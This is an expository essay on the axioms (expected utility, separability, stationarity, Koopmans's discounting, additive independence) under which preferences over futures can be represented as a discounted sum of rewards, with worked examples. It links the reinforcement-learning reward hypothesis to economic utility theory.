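# Which axioms about preferences over futures justify representing goals as additive reward

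## Goals, preferences over futures, and the sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. The designer sets the task by choosing the rewards. For example, a cleaning robot might receive plus one for every can it picks up, and a robot in a maze might receive minus one for every step it takes there. The agent then looks for the behavior with the highest expected total reward. Anyone who sets a task this way assumes that the sum of these rewards can represent what the designer wants.

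Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated that working assumption as a hypothesis in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, also credit Michael Littman with the idea. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, pair it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Someone who accepts both has to conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) are warier, and in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* they list the hypothesis as one of their field's dogmas.

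Economists have used nearly the same formula since 1937 to describe how people trade off present against later consumption. In both fields, we find out what the formula assumes by asking which preferences it can reproduce.

### Futures, preferences and lotteries

A future is a complete sequence of events. In economics it is usually a stream of consumption, with one amount per period. In reinforcement learning it is a history, which alternates between the agent's observations and actions: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. An observation and the action that follows it form a transition.

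A preference relation ranks futures. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as such a ranking. The ranking is not tied to any particular environment, so it covers histories that could never occur in the agent's actual environment.

Because the environment responds partly by chance, an agent usually chooses a lottery, or probability distribution, over futures rather than a specific future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example with money in place of futures: a 50% chance of winning $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. A rule for choosing actions, together with an environment, likewise produces a lottery over futures, so a ranking of lotteries also ranks such rules in that environment.

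A representation theorem shows that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when a formula of a certain shape ranks the options the same way. Anyone who uses the formula therefore accepts the axioms, and the formula cannot represent a goal that breaks one of them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to a notation. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. It gets its meaning only from the preferences that the whole reward function expresses, once there is a rule for combining rewards.

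### When can utilities be added?

A utility function assigns higher numbers to better options. If only the ranking matters, the utility is ordinal, and any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good utility function. Ordinal utilities can't meaningfully be added over time. For example, if a poor day gets 0, a fair day 2 and a good day 3, then two fair days total 4, while a good day followed by a poor one totals 3. Squaring the numbers gives 0, 4 and 9, which keeps the ranking of single days the same. But the two fair days now total 8 and the good day followed by a poor one totals 9, so the ranking of the two streams is reversed.

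Adding rewards requires a cardinal utility, meaning one in which the sizes of differences are meaningful. Such a utility can only be changed from u to au + b, with a greater than zero, which sets a new unit and a new zero. When futures differ in length, even the choice of zero can matter, because adding a positive b to every step favors longer futures over shorter ones. For example, a robot that gets −1 per step in a maze has a reason to leave, but adding 2 to every step gives it a reason to stay.

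Where could a cardinal utility come from? In the 1930s economists could infer from market behavior which bundles of goods a person liked better, and no more than that. Paul Samuelson's article "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937) was an attempt to get further by watching people spend over time. He imagined someone who receives a sum of money at the start of a period, earns interest at rate r on whatever remains, and spends x(t) at each moment t. He assumed that this person maximizes

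J = ∫ U(x(t)) e^(−πt) dt,

where U is the utility of spending at a given rate and π is the rate at which the person discounts later utility. Spending at time t uses up only e^(−rt) of today's money per unit. Under the best plan a unit of today's money must buy the same discounted utility at every moment, which gives

U′(x) = λ e^((π−r)t)

for some constant λ. An observer who knows r and π, and who sees how spending changes over time, can therefore work out U′ and integrate it to recover U, up to a unit and a zero. To find π, the observer looks for the interest rate at which the person spends evenly, because U′ is then constant and r must equal π.

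Samuelson assumed the sum in order to measure utility. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the theory of discounted utility was incidental to Samuelson's paper, and that Samuelson doubted the measurement as well. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such an integral. He did not offer it as an ideal either, and he disavowed any connection between his utility and welfare.

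Economists took up the formula almost at once. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, put this down largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, since nobody had evidence that people behaved that way. In its usual form, with separate periods, the value at time t of a consumption stream is

u(cₜ) + γu(cₜ₊₁) + γ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ).

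The number γ is the discount factor and ρ is the discount rate. At a rate of 5% a year, γ is about 0.95, and a unit of utility ten years away counts for about 0.61 today.

### The expected utility axioms

Choices under risk offer another way to derive a cardinal utility, one that does not assume a sum over time. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's utilities. John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces this history back to the ordinalists' attack on numerical utility.

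Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result assumes four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries A, B and C. The notation pA + (1−p)C means the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the mixture pA + (1−p)C is exactly as good as B.

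Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but not to have no view. This excludes someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be compared, and in 1962 Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness. Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same probability of heads. One pays an apple on heads, the other pays a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the probability of heads. Many economists were skeptical of this axiom at first, and it rules out some forms of risk aversion that reinforcement learning researchers have since tried to incorporate. Continuity fails for anyone who gives one value absolute priority over another. For example, if someone thinks no pleasure, however great, is worth any added chance of death, there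 is no added chance at which they would be indifferent between accepting the risk and forgoing the pleasure.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and such that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its futures. This u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

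The proof constructs u, as a small example shows. Suppose a robot looks after a plant for two days, and each day it either waters the plant or leaves it alone. The owner wants the plant watered once, preferably on the first day. Watering twice drowns it, which is the worst of the four possible histories. The best history (water, leave) gets a utility of 1, and the worst (water, water) gets 0. For each of the other two, we ask the owner which lottery between the best and worst histories would be exactly as good. Suppose (leave, water) is as good as a 90% chance of the best history and a 10% chance of the worst, and (leave, leave) is as good as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst. Their utilities are then 0.9 and 0.4.

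Suppose the owner is offered a coin toss between (leave, water) and (leave, leave). By independence, we can replace each prize with its break-even lottery without changing how good the toss is. The toss is therefore as good as a lottery with a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 chance of the best history and a 0.35 chance of the worst. The owner should prefer a 70% chance of the best history to the toss, and prefer the toss to a 60% chance. Every lottery over the four histories reduces in the same way to a single probability of the best one, and that probability is the lottery's expected utility.

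Differences in utility now have a meaning too. A is better than B by as much as C is better than D when u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging and halving gives ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C), which means that the owner is indifferent between a fair coin toss for A or D and one for B or C. The owner's choices can reveal this indifference.

Fievet notes that a utility derived from risky choices reflects a person's attitude to risk, whereas Samuelson's was meant to measure how strongly a person desires something. The four axioms do not guarantee that the two agree.

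### Markov decision processes and the return

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, probabilities for the next state and the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects what comes next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In more general settings, a policy may depend on the entire history.

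The return is the total that the agent tries to maximize on average. From time t onward it is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …,

which is Samuelson's sum with rewards in place of utilities of consumption. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the total is finite even when the task never ends: a reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.9 adds up to 10. The discount factor need not be constant. Bowling and colleagues let it depend on the transition, and multiply each reward by the discount factors of all the transitions before it. A factor of 1 throughout gives a plain total, and a factor of 0 cuts off everything that follows, like the end of a game.

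Most learning algorithms exploit the recursive form of the return, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. An agent can estimate how good a state is from the next reward and its estimate for the next state, without going back over how it got there. For this to work, the reward must also be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest transition.

### Why the existence of a reward is not enough

It may look as though the expected utility axioms already settle the hypothesis. Take any utility u over histories, of any shape, and let h·t be the history h followed by the transition t. Now define the reward for t after h as the change in utility that it brings:

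r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Summing these rewards along a history cancels the intermediate utilities and leaves the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. The subtracted term is the same for every history, so the total reward ranks all lotteries just as u does. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially. If the hypothesis claims only that some reward exists, it adds nothing to the four axioms.

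The plant example shows the problem with this reward. Applying the definition also requires utilities for the shorter histories. Suppose the owner assigns utility 0.4 to every history without watering, including the empty one, and utility 1 to a single day with watering.

| History | Utility | Reward on day one | Reward on day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| water, leave | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| leave, water | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
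| leave, leave | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| water, water | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |

The rewards in each row add up to its utility minus 0.4, as required. But the reward for watering is 0.6, 0.5 or −1 depending on what came before. If the robot has no moisture sensor and observes the same thing every morning, its latest transition does not determine which reward applies. This is a minor problem over two days, but over a long life, computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past, which neither a bounded agent nor a bounded observer has.

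No choice of Markov rewards can represent the owner's preferences. After a day of watering, the owner prefers that the robot leave the plant alone, so the reward would have to be higher for leaving it alone than for watering. After a day of leaving it alone, the owner prefers watering, so the reward would have to be higher for watering. Discounting doesn't help, because multiplying both second-day rewards by the same nonnegative factor never reverses their order. Yet the owner's preferences satisfy all four expected utility axioms.

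The designer could give the robot a counter of past waterings and let the reward depend on the count. That works here, and a large enough record would work for any goal, but a reward that depends on a record of the whole past is just a history-dependent reward. The hypothesis becomes a substantive claim once the observations are fixed and the reward must depend only on the latest transition.

The four axioms constrain how preferences depend on chance but not how they depend on time, so justifying additive reward takes further assumptions. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans found axioms that yield the discounted sum for streams without risk. For lotteries over histories, Bowling and colleagues proved that, given the four axioms, one more axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to represent the preferences. What do such axioms require of preferences over futures,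 and which goals satisfy them?

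## Certain futures, 1960 to 1982: separability, stationarity and impatience

Economists first answered this question for futures without risk. They asked what must be true of a person's ranking of consumption streams (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), each known exactly, for a discounted sum to reproduce it. Separability allows the ranking to be represented by a sum. Stationarity then makes the weights on its terms shrink or grow at a constant rate, and a condition on the distant future ensures that they shrink.

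### Separability and the sum

A set of periods is separable if the ranking of outcomes in those periods does not depend on what happens in the others. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives an example with goods in place of periods. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle if she has none, so her ranking of vehicles is not separable from gasoline. In the earlier plant example, the owner's preferences are not separable over time, because whether watering is good on day two depends on what the robot did on day one.

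If a ranking comes from a sum v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ), every set of periods is separable, because whatever two streams have in common cancels when we compare their totals. Debreu (1960) proved a converse in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, where continuity means that a small enough change in the outcomes never reverses a strict preference. Suppose also that the possible outcomes in each period form a continuum, such as amounts of money, and that at least three periods affect the ranking. If every set of periods is separable, then some sum of period utilities gives the same ranking.

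The period utilities are unique up to the choice of a common unit and a separate zero for each period. They are therefore cardinal, even though the person has ranked only streams, not lotteries. Debreu's theorem gives conditions under which preferences have the additive representation that Samuelson had assumed.

Why must three periods matter? With only two, separability requires that a better outcome in one period be better whatever the other period contains. Any function that increases in both x₁ and x₂ has this property, and not all such functions can be rewritten as sums. Bergstrom's example is

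U(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂².

Here (1, 1) and (3, 0) both have utility 3, while (3, 2) and (8, 1) both have utility 17. If a sum v₁ + v₂ gave the same ranking, we would have

v₁(1) + v₂(1) = v₁(3) + v₂(0),

v₁(3) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(1).

Adding the two equations and canceling gives v₁(1) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(0), so (1, 2) and (8, 0) should be equally good. But their utilities are 7 and 8. For two periods we therefore have to assume that such cancellations always work, which Bergstrom calls the double cancellation condition. Wakker (1991) explains in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* that Debreu used a weaker requirement, the hexagon condition.

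A third period makes the extra assumption unnecessary, because changes in it can be used to compare changes in the other two. Suppose every set of periods is separable, and someone ranks the first two periods by Bergstrom's U whenever the third is held fixed. Let c and d be outcomes for period three such that improving c to d is worth as much as raising period one from 1 to 3. Then (1, 2, d) ~ (3, 2, c), and U gives (3, 2, c) ~ (8, 1, c). We also have (3, 1, c) ~ (1, 1, d) ~ (3, 0, d), so improving c to d is worth as much as raising period two from 0 to 1. By separability, (8, 1, c) ~ (8, 0, d). Together these give (1, 2, d) ~ (8, 0, d), but U does not rank (1, 2) and (8, 0) equally. So no one can rank the first two periods by U if their preferences make every set of the three periods separable.

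This argument requires outcomes c and d that match exactly, so Debreu assumed a continuum. Many reinforcement learning tasks have few possible observations, and then separability of every set does not always guarantee a sum. Wakker describes the fully general necessary and sufficient conditions as very complicated, but he found an easier case. If outcomes are equally spaced, so that one step up in one period exactly offsets one step down in another with nothing in between, a much weaker form of separability is enough, even for two periods.

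Checking every set of periods for separability would be laborious, since ten periods have 1,022 subsets other than the empty set and the whole. William Gorman proved in 1968 that if two separable sets overlap, meaning that they share at least one period and neither contains the other, then their union, their intersection and the parts they do not share, separately and together, are also separable. With three periods, it is therefore enough to check {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Their intersection is {2}, and the parts they do not share are {1} and {3}, which together form {1, 3}. With ten periods, it is enough to check the nine pairs of neighboring periods.

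The theorem requires separability in a strict sense, in which an improvement within the set always improves the whole stream. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives counterexamples for a looser sense, in which an improvement may also make no difference. Ranking streams by their worst period is separable only in the looser sense, and no sum can reproduce this ranking. Under it, (2, 2, 5) is better than (1, 3, 5), but (2, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0) are equally good.

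### Koopmans's axioms

Debreu's sum can have a different utility function in every period. The discounted sum requires the same function throughout, multiplied by a constant factor at each step. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, found axioms that give this for infinite streams. He was investigating the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people prefer their satisfactions sooner. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, Koopmans took his method from von Neumann and Morgenstern, starting from a ranking of whole streams and deriving the utility of a single period from it.

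Koopmans's analysis had technical faults. He never stated exactly which streams the preferences covered, and his axioms turned out to force utility to be bounded, which he had not intended. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired these faults. Write ax for the stream that begins with outcome a and continues with stream x, and abx for the stream that begins with a, then b, and continues with x. Besides completeness and transitivity, their version has six axioms:

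- Initial-tradeoff independence: abx ≽ cdx exactly when aby ≽ cdy.
- Stationarity: ax ≽ ay exactly when x ≽ y.
- Sensitivity: for some a, b and x, ax is strictly better than bx.
- Constant-equivalence: every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream (c, c, c, …).
- Tail robustness: if x is better than a constant stream of c, then following x for T periods and switching to c forever is also better than constant c, for every large enough T. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better".
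- Continuity, which they need only among streams that stay constant after some fixed period.

Initial-tradeoff independence makes the first two periods separable from the rest. A person violates it if they prefer fish today and steak tomorrow to the reverse, except when they will have steak the day after tomorrow.

Under stationarity, removing a shared first outcome and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change a preference. Someone who would take one apple today over two tomorrow must then also take one apple in 30 days over two in 31. Suppose a person discounts by a factor of 0.99 per day and multiplies the utility of every day except today by a further 0.4. Two apples tomorrow are worth 2 × 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.79, so this person takes the one apple today. For days 30 and 31, the extra 0.4 applies to both options, so the two apples are worth 1.98 times as much as the one,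 and the person chooses them. These preferences are additive and violate only stationarity. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition of the model empirically, and experimenters have often observed such reversals.

Stationarity concerns two comparisons that a person makes on the same day, whereas time consistency means that a plan preferred today is still preferred when the time comes to carry it out. Each property implies the other if the person ranks futures in the same way every day, counting from the present. The apple lover who ranks futures this way will plan to wait for the second apple on day 31 but will take the single apple when day 30 arrives.

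Sensitivity excludes people who do not care what happens in the first period. Ranking streams by their long-run average violates it, because no single period affects the average. Constant-equivalence excludes streams that are infinitely good. For example, if u(c) = c and the discount factor is ½, then each period of the stream (1, 2, 4, 8, …) contributes 1 to the total, so the stream is better than any constant one. Continuity fails for someone who compares streams by today's outcome and considers tomorrow's only to break ties, because no improvement tomorrow could then make up for the slightest loss today. Tail robustness limits the influence of the remote future, and an example in the derivation below shows what happens without it.

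### From the axioms to the discounted sum

Bleichrodt and colleagues' proof begins by spreading separability over all the periods. Initial-tradeoff independence makes {1, 2} separable. If we put a shared outcome in front of the streams, stationarity carries the result over to {2, 3}, then to {3, 4}, and so on. Stationarity also makes the set of all periods from the second onward separable, because we can remove a shared first outcome whatever it is. The same holds from the third period onward, and from every later one. Since these sets overlap, Gorman's theorem makes every set separable. Now take streams that vary for T periods and then stay at some outcome a forever. The value of such a stream is a sum

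v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v_T(x_T) + R_T(a),

where R_T(a) is the value of having a in every period after T. We can choose the zeros so that every function is 0 at the same outcome.

Putting the same outcome in front of all these streams delays everything else in them by one period. By stationarity the ranking does not change, so v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + … ranks the streams the same way as v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …. Two sums that give the same ranking can differ only in their unit and their zeros, and we have already fixed the zeros. A change of unit affects every term equally, so v₂ = γv₁, v₃ = γv₂ and so on, with the same positive γ each time. If we write u for v₁, the utility of outcome x in period t is γᵗ⁻¹u(x).

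So far γ could be any positive number. To narrow it down, consider the stream that gives a forever and let R(a) be its value. Putting one more a in front produces the same stream again. Therefore

R(a) = u(a) + γR(a).

If γ were 1, u(a) would have to be 0 for every outcome a, so the first period would not matter. Sensitivity rules this out. For any other γ, R(a) = u(a)/(1 − γ).

Tail robustness rules out γ greater than 1. Suppose γ = 2, bread has utility 0 and cake has utility 1. Bread forever has a value of 0 and cake forever has a value of 1/(1 − 2) = −1, so bread forever is better. But cake for T days followed by bread forever has a value of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1, so it is better than bread forever, however large T is. This violates tail robustness, which requires that if cake forever is worse than bread forever, a long enough run of cake followed by bread forever is worse too.

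Only values of γ between 0 and 1 remain, so u(a)/(1 − γ) equals u(a) + γu(a) + γ²u(a) + …. The value of every stream that eventually becomes constant is therefore its discounted sum. For any other stream, we replace everything after some period with a constant, then move that period later and later. By tail robustness, the values of these modified streams approach the value of the original. Conversely, any discounted sum with a continuous, nonconstant u satisfies all the axioms on the streams for which the sum is finite. The discount factor is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

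Impatience follows from this result. Suppose u(a) is greater than u(b). Having a first and then b, instead of b first and then a, improves the value by

u(a) + γu(b) − u(b) − γu(a) = (1 − γ)(u(a) − u(b)),

which is positive. None of the axioms mentions a preference for having good things sooner.

The derivation of impatience depends on an endless future. *Separable Preferences*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a theorem that Peter Fishburn published in 1970 for streams of fixed length. Separability, continuity, sensitivity and a version of stationarity still give the sum of γᵗu(xₜ), but γ can be any positive number. With γ = 2 and three days, cake on the last day is worth four times as much as cake on the first. A person who prefers to save the best for last can therefore satisfy all of these axioms. Likewise, separability and stationarity do not imply impatience in a reinforcement learning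 task that always ends after the same number of steps.

An observer can recover both u and γ from a person's rankings. Suppose someone receives free cinema tickets in each of three months, and we learn that she is indifferent between the following streams, for any number x of tickets in month three:

(1, 0, x) ~ (0, 4, x), (4, 0, x) ~ (1, 4, x), (9, 0, x) ~ (4, 4, x).

In each case, getting four tickets instead of none in month two makes up for a loss in month one, from 1 ticket to 0, from 4 to 1, or from 9 to 4. These three losses are therefore equal in utility, so we can set u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1, u(4) = 2 and u(9) = 3. The month-two gain makes up for a loss of 1, so it is also worth 1. Under stationarity, it is worth γ(u(4) − u(0)) = 2γ, so γ must be ½.

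We can now predict new choices. Tickets in month three have a weight of ¼, so she should prefer (1, 4, 9), worth 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75, to (4, 1, 0), worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. She should like (9, 4, 1) even more, at 4.25, because it has the most tickets in the first month. She should also be indifferent between (x, 1, 0) and (x, 0, 4), because both add ½ to the value of x. If she is not, her preferences break stationarity, and if her preference between them depends on x, they break separability.

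### Values that need not be sums

Koopmans also found what remains if we give up initial-tradeoff independence and keep a weaker condition, that the ranking of today's outcomes does not depend on the future. The value of a stream then has the recursive form

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)).

So the value depends only on the utility of the present outcome and the value of the remaining future, but the rule V that combines them need not be addition.

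Becker and Boyd (2002) give a short proof in *Recursive Utility*. They take a function U that represents the ranking, fix any future z and define u(a) as U(az). If u(a) = u(b), then a and b are equally good before z and, by the weaker condition, before any other future. The value of a stream therefore depends on its first outcome only through u. By stationarity, two futures with the same U are equally good after any first outcome, so the value depends on the future only through U. The value of the whole stream is then some function V of these two numbers.

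For the discounted sum, V(u, w) = u + γw. Becker and Boyd describe another recursive utility, which Larry Epstein and J. Allan Hynes introduced in 1983. In a simplified form, each day's outcome has a number q between 0 and 1, and lower is better. The cost of a stream is

q₁ + q₁q₂ + q₁q₂q₃ + ….

A good day lowers the weight of everything that follows, so the choice between starting with (0.5, 0.5) and starting with (0.4, 0.7) can depend on the later days. If q is 0.5 on every later day, the streams score 1.00 and 0.96, where lower is better, so the person prefers to start with (0.4, 0.7). If q is 0.8 on every later day, they score 1.75 and 1.80, so the person prefers to start with (0.5, 0.5). This reversal violates initial-tradeoff independence, but the preferences are still stationary.

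These preferences count as additive reward only if the discount factor can vary. Koopmans's sense of the term requires a constant discount factor, and no constant will work here. If we define value as minus the cost, the value of a stream is −q₁ + q₁ × (the value of the rest). This is a sum of rewards with reward −q and discount factor q, both of which depend only on the current outcome. Reinforcement learning theorists who allow the discount factor to vary with the transition would accept it as additive reward. Initial-tradeoff independence is therefore stronger than additive reward requires in this wider sense. In 1968 Hirofumi Uzawa studied preferences of this kind, with value equal to u(now) + δ(u(now)) × (the value of the rest), where δ is a discount factor that varies with present utility.

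Becker and Boyd collect objections to a constant discount factor. A consumer who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit, unless the interest rate equals the rate of impatience. If households differ in patience, the most patient one ends up owning all the capital, while the others spend their wages paying their debts. John Hicks objected to separability itself. He argued that how much someone would give up today for more consumption in some later period should depend on what they plan to consume just before and after that period. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey wrote in 1984 that the only reason to study the additive case was that it is easy to work with.

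Recursive utility keeps much of that convenience. A person who applies it at every date is time consistent, and a planner can still work with the present outcome and the value of what remains. So neither time consistency nor planning recursively is enough to justify a sum of rewards.

In 1964, Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson studied this recursive structure more closely and described a property they called time perspective, which means that, on a suitable utility scale, putting the same outcome in front of two streams brings their values closer together. The intuition, according to HET Website, is that the longer streams have more in common. Temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that Bowling and colleagues later used for rewards, is more demanding because it requires a given transition to shrink the difference by the same factor for every pair of futures.

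### Single dated outcomes

Many studies of impatience offer simpler choices, such as $100 now or $110 in a year. *Time Preference* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1982) gives axioms for such choices, where a person receives one outcome x at time t and nothing at any other time. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, the axioms require that more money is better, that getting money sooner is better, and that delaying both options by the same amount does not change the preference between them. Fishburn and Rubinstein assume impatience, whereas Koopmans derived it. For positive amounts of money, these axioms imply that preferences can be represented by giving each dated outcome the value γᵗu(x).

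Even if someone's choices between dated outcomes satisfy stationarity perfectly, they do not reveal a discount factor, because any factor between 0 and 1 will fit them. Suppose u(x) = x and γ = 0.9. Then $100 now is worth 100 and $110 in a year is worth 99. With u(x) = x² and γ = 0.81, they are worth 10,000 and 9,801. Squaring never changes the order of positive numbers, so both formulas rank every pair of dated outcomes the same way. More generally, raising γᵗu(x) to a positive power k gives (γᵏ)ᵗu(x)ᵏ, a discounted utility with discount factor γᵏ. By choosing k, we can make that factor any number between 0 and 1.

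Choices between streams of payments can reveal the discount factor, because the value of a stream is a sum of discounted utilities. Suppose someone must choose between $60 now plus $60 in a year and $100 now. With u(x) = x and γ = 0.9, the two payments are worth 60 + 54 = 114, which is more than 100. With u(x) = x² and γ = 0.81, they are worth 3,600 + 2,916 = 6,516, which is less than 10,000. Researchers who estimate a discount factor from single payments have to assume the shape of u or measure it separately.

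Governments and their advisers widely use constant discounting. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* mentions its use in decisions from climate policy to the choice of dam materials, and describes the axioms behind it as essentially those of expected utility plus stationarity. This description is fair for single dated outcomes, but a policy usually has effects in many years, and a planner who adds them up must also assume separability.

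### Treating all periods equally

Discounting seems harder to defend when the periods are generations. Frank Ramsey had dismissed it in 1928 as a weakness of the imagination. Suppose we want to treat all periods equally, so that swapping the outcomes of any two periods leaves a stream equally good. Suppose we also accept the Pareto condition, that a stream becomes better if one period improves and no other gets worse. For futures of a fixed finite length, the sum of utilities satisfies both conditions. For infinite streams, Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous utility function satisfies both. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that even without continuity, no rule that assigns a number to every infinite stream can satisfy both.

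A proof needs only streams of zeros and ones. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. For every real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that has a 1 in period n if rₙ is less than p, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be the same stream with one of its zeros changed to a 1. The Pareto condition requires y(p) to get a higher number than x(p), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

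Take any q greater than p. The stream x(q) has all the ones of x(p) and infinitely many others. If the extra 1 in y(p) falls in a period where x(q) has a 0, we can move it to one of these other periods, and equal treatment means the move doesn't change the number y(p) gets. Then x(q) has a 1 wherever y(p) does, and in other periods too. So x(q) gets a higher number than y(p), and the gap for q lies entirely above the gap for p. This gives a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are too few fractions for every gap to have its own, because we can list the fractions but not the real numbers. So the numbers we assumed cannot exist.

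Treating periods equally therefore requires giving something up, and the overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed, gives up numerical representation. It counts one stream as at least as good as another if its running total of undiscounted utility is at least as high from some period on. This treats periods equally and satisfies the Pareto condition, but it leaves some pairs of streams unranked. For example, the running totals of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, and those of (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. The higher total alternates between the two streams forever, so neither counts as at least as good as the other. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no numerical function can preserve the overtaking ranking.

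The long-run average gives each future a number, at least if we use the lowest level to which the average keeps returning when it does not converge. It treats periods equally but violates the Pareto condition. A million years of misery followed by endless comfort has the same average as comfort from the start. HET Website bases an ethical argument for discounting on such cases. A planner who ignores any finite number of periods would starve one generation for a tiny permanent gain, and requiring sensitivity prevents this. But sensitivity alone does not require discounting, since the overtaking criterion is sensitive to every period and does not discount. The argument for discounting also needs the other axioms, in particular that a number can represent the ranking.

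*Separable Preferences* compares the three criteria by asking when to cut down a tree. If the owner cuts it in year T, she gets a utility of 1 in each of the T years from then on, and 0 in every other year. With discounting, the value of cutting in year T is γᵀ(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is highest when γᵀ is close to ½. She should cut the tree in year 7 if γ is 0.9 and in year 69 if γ is 0.99. Under the overtaking criterion, waiting another year is always better, so no year is best and an owner who keeps waiting never gets anything. Under the long-run average, every choice is worth 0 because each gives only finitely many good years, so cutting the tree immediately is as good as any other choice.

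## Uncertain futures, 1975 to 1989: why risk makes additivity a stronger demand

Koopmans and Debreu considered only streams without risk. Suppose a sum of utilities reproduces someone's ranking of these streams, and their preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms. That person still might not rank lotteries by the average of that sum.

If a total S of nonnegative utilities ranks the streams correctly, then so do √S and S², but the averages of the three rank lotteries differently. For two periods, *Time Preferences, Conditional Risk Preferences, and Two-Period Cardinal Utility* (Rossman and Selden, 1978) states that if U is any utility that ranks riskless pairs of outcomes, then the utility whose average ranks lotteries is h(U) for some increasing function h. Choices between riskless pairs do not restrict h any further.

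For example, suppose each of two days brings either 10, which has utility 1, or 0, which has utility 0. An all-or-nothing lottery gives an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0). A one-good-day lottery gives an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10).

| Utility of a stream | All-or-nothing lottery | One-good-day lottery |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 |
| √S | 0.71 | 1 |
| S² | 2 | 1 |

Three people with these utilities rank all certain streams the same way but disagree about the two lotteries. One is indifferent between them, one prefers the guaranteed good day, and one prefers to gamble on having two.

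### Additive independence

In both lotteries, each day has a one-half chance of bringing 10. They differ only in whether the good days come together. Additive independence is the condition that two lotteries are equally good whenever they give each outcome the same probability in each period, so it rules out preferring one of these lotteries to the other.

Every additive utility satisfies this condition, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Whatever the period utilities v₁ and v₂ are, and however heavily they discount the second day, both lotteries are worth

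½v₁(10) + ½v₁(0) + ½v₂(10) + ½v₂(0).

Conversely, the expected utility axioms and additive independence together imply an additive utility. Choose any fixed stream (a, b) for comparison. An even chance of (x, y) or (a, b) gives the same chances on each day as an even chance of (x, b) or (a, y), so the two lotteries are equally good. Therefore U(x, y) + U(a, b) = U(x, b) + U(a, y), or

U(x, y) = U(x, b) + [U(a, y) − U(a, b)].

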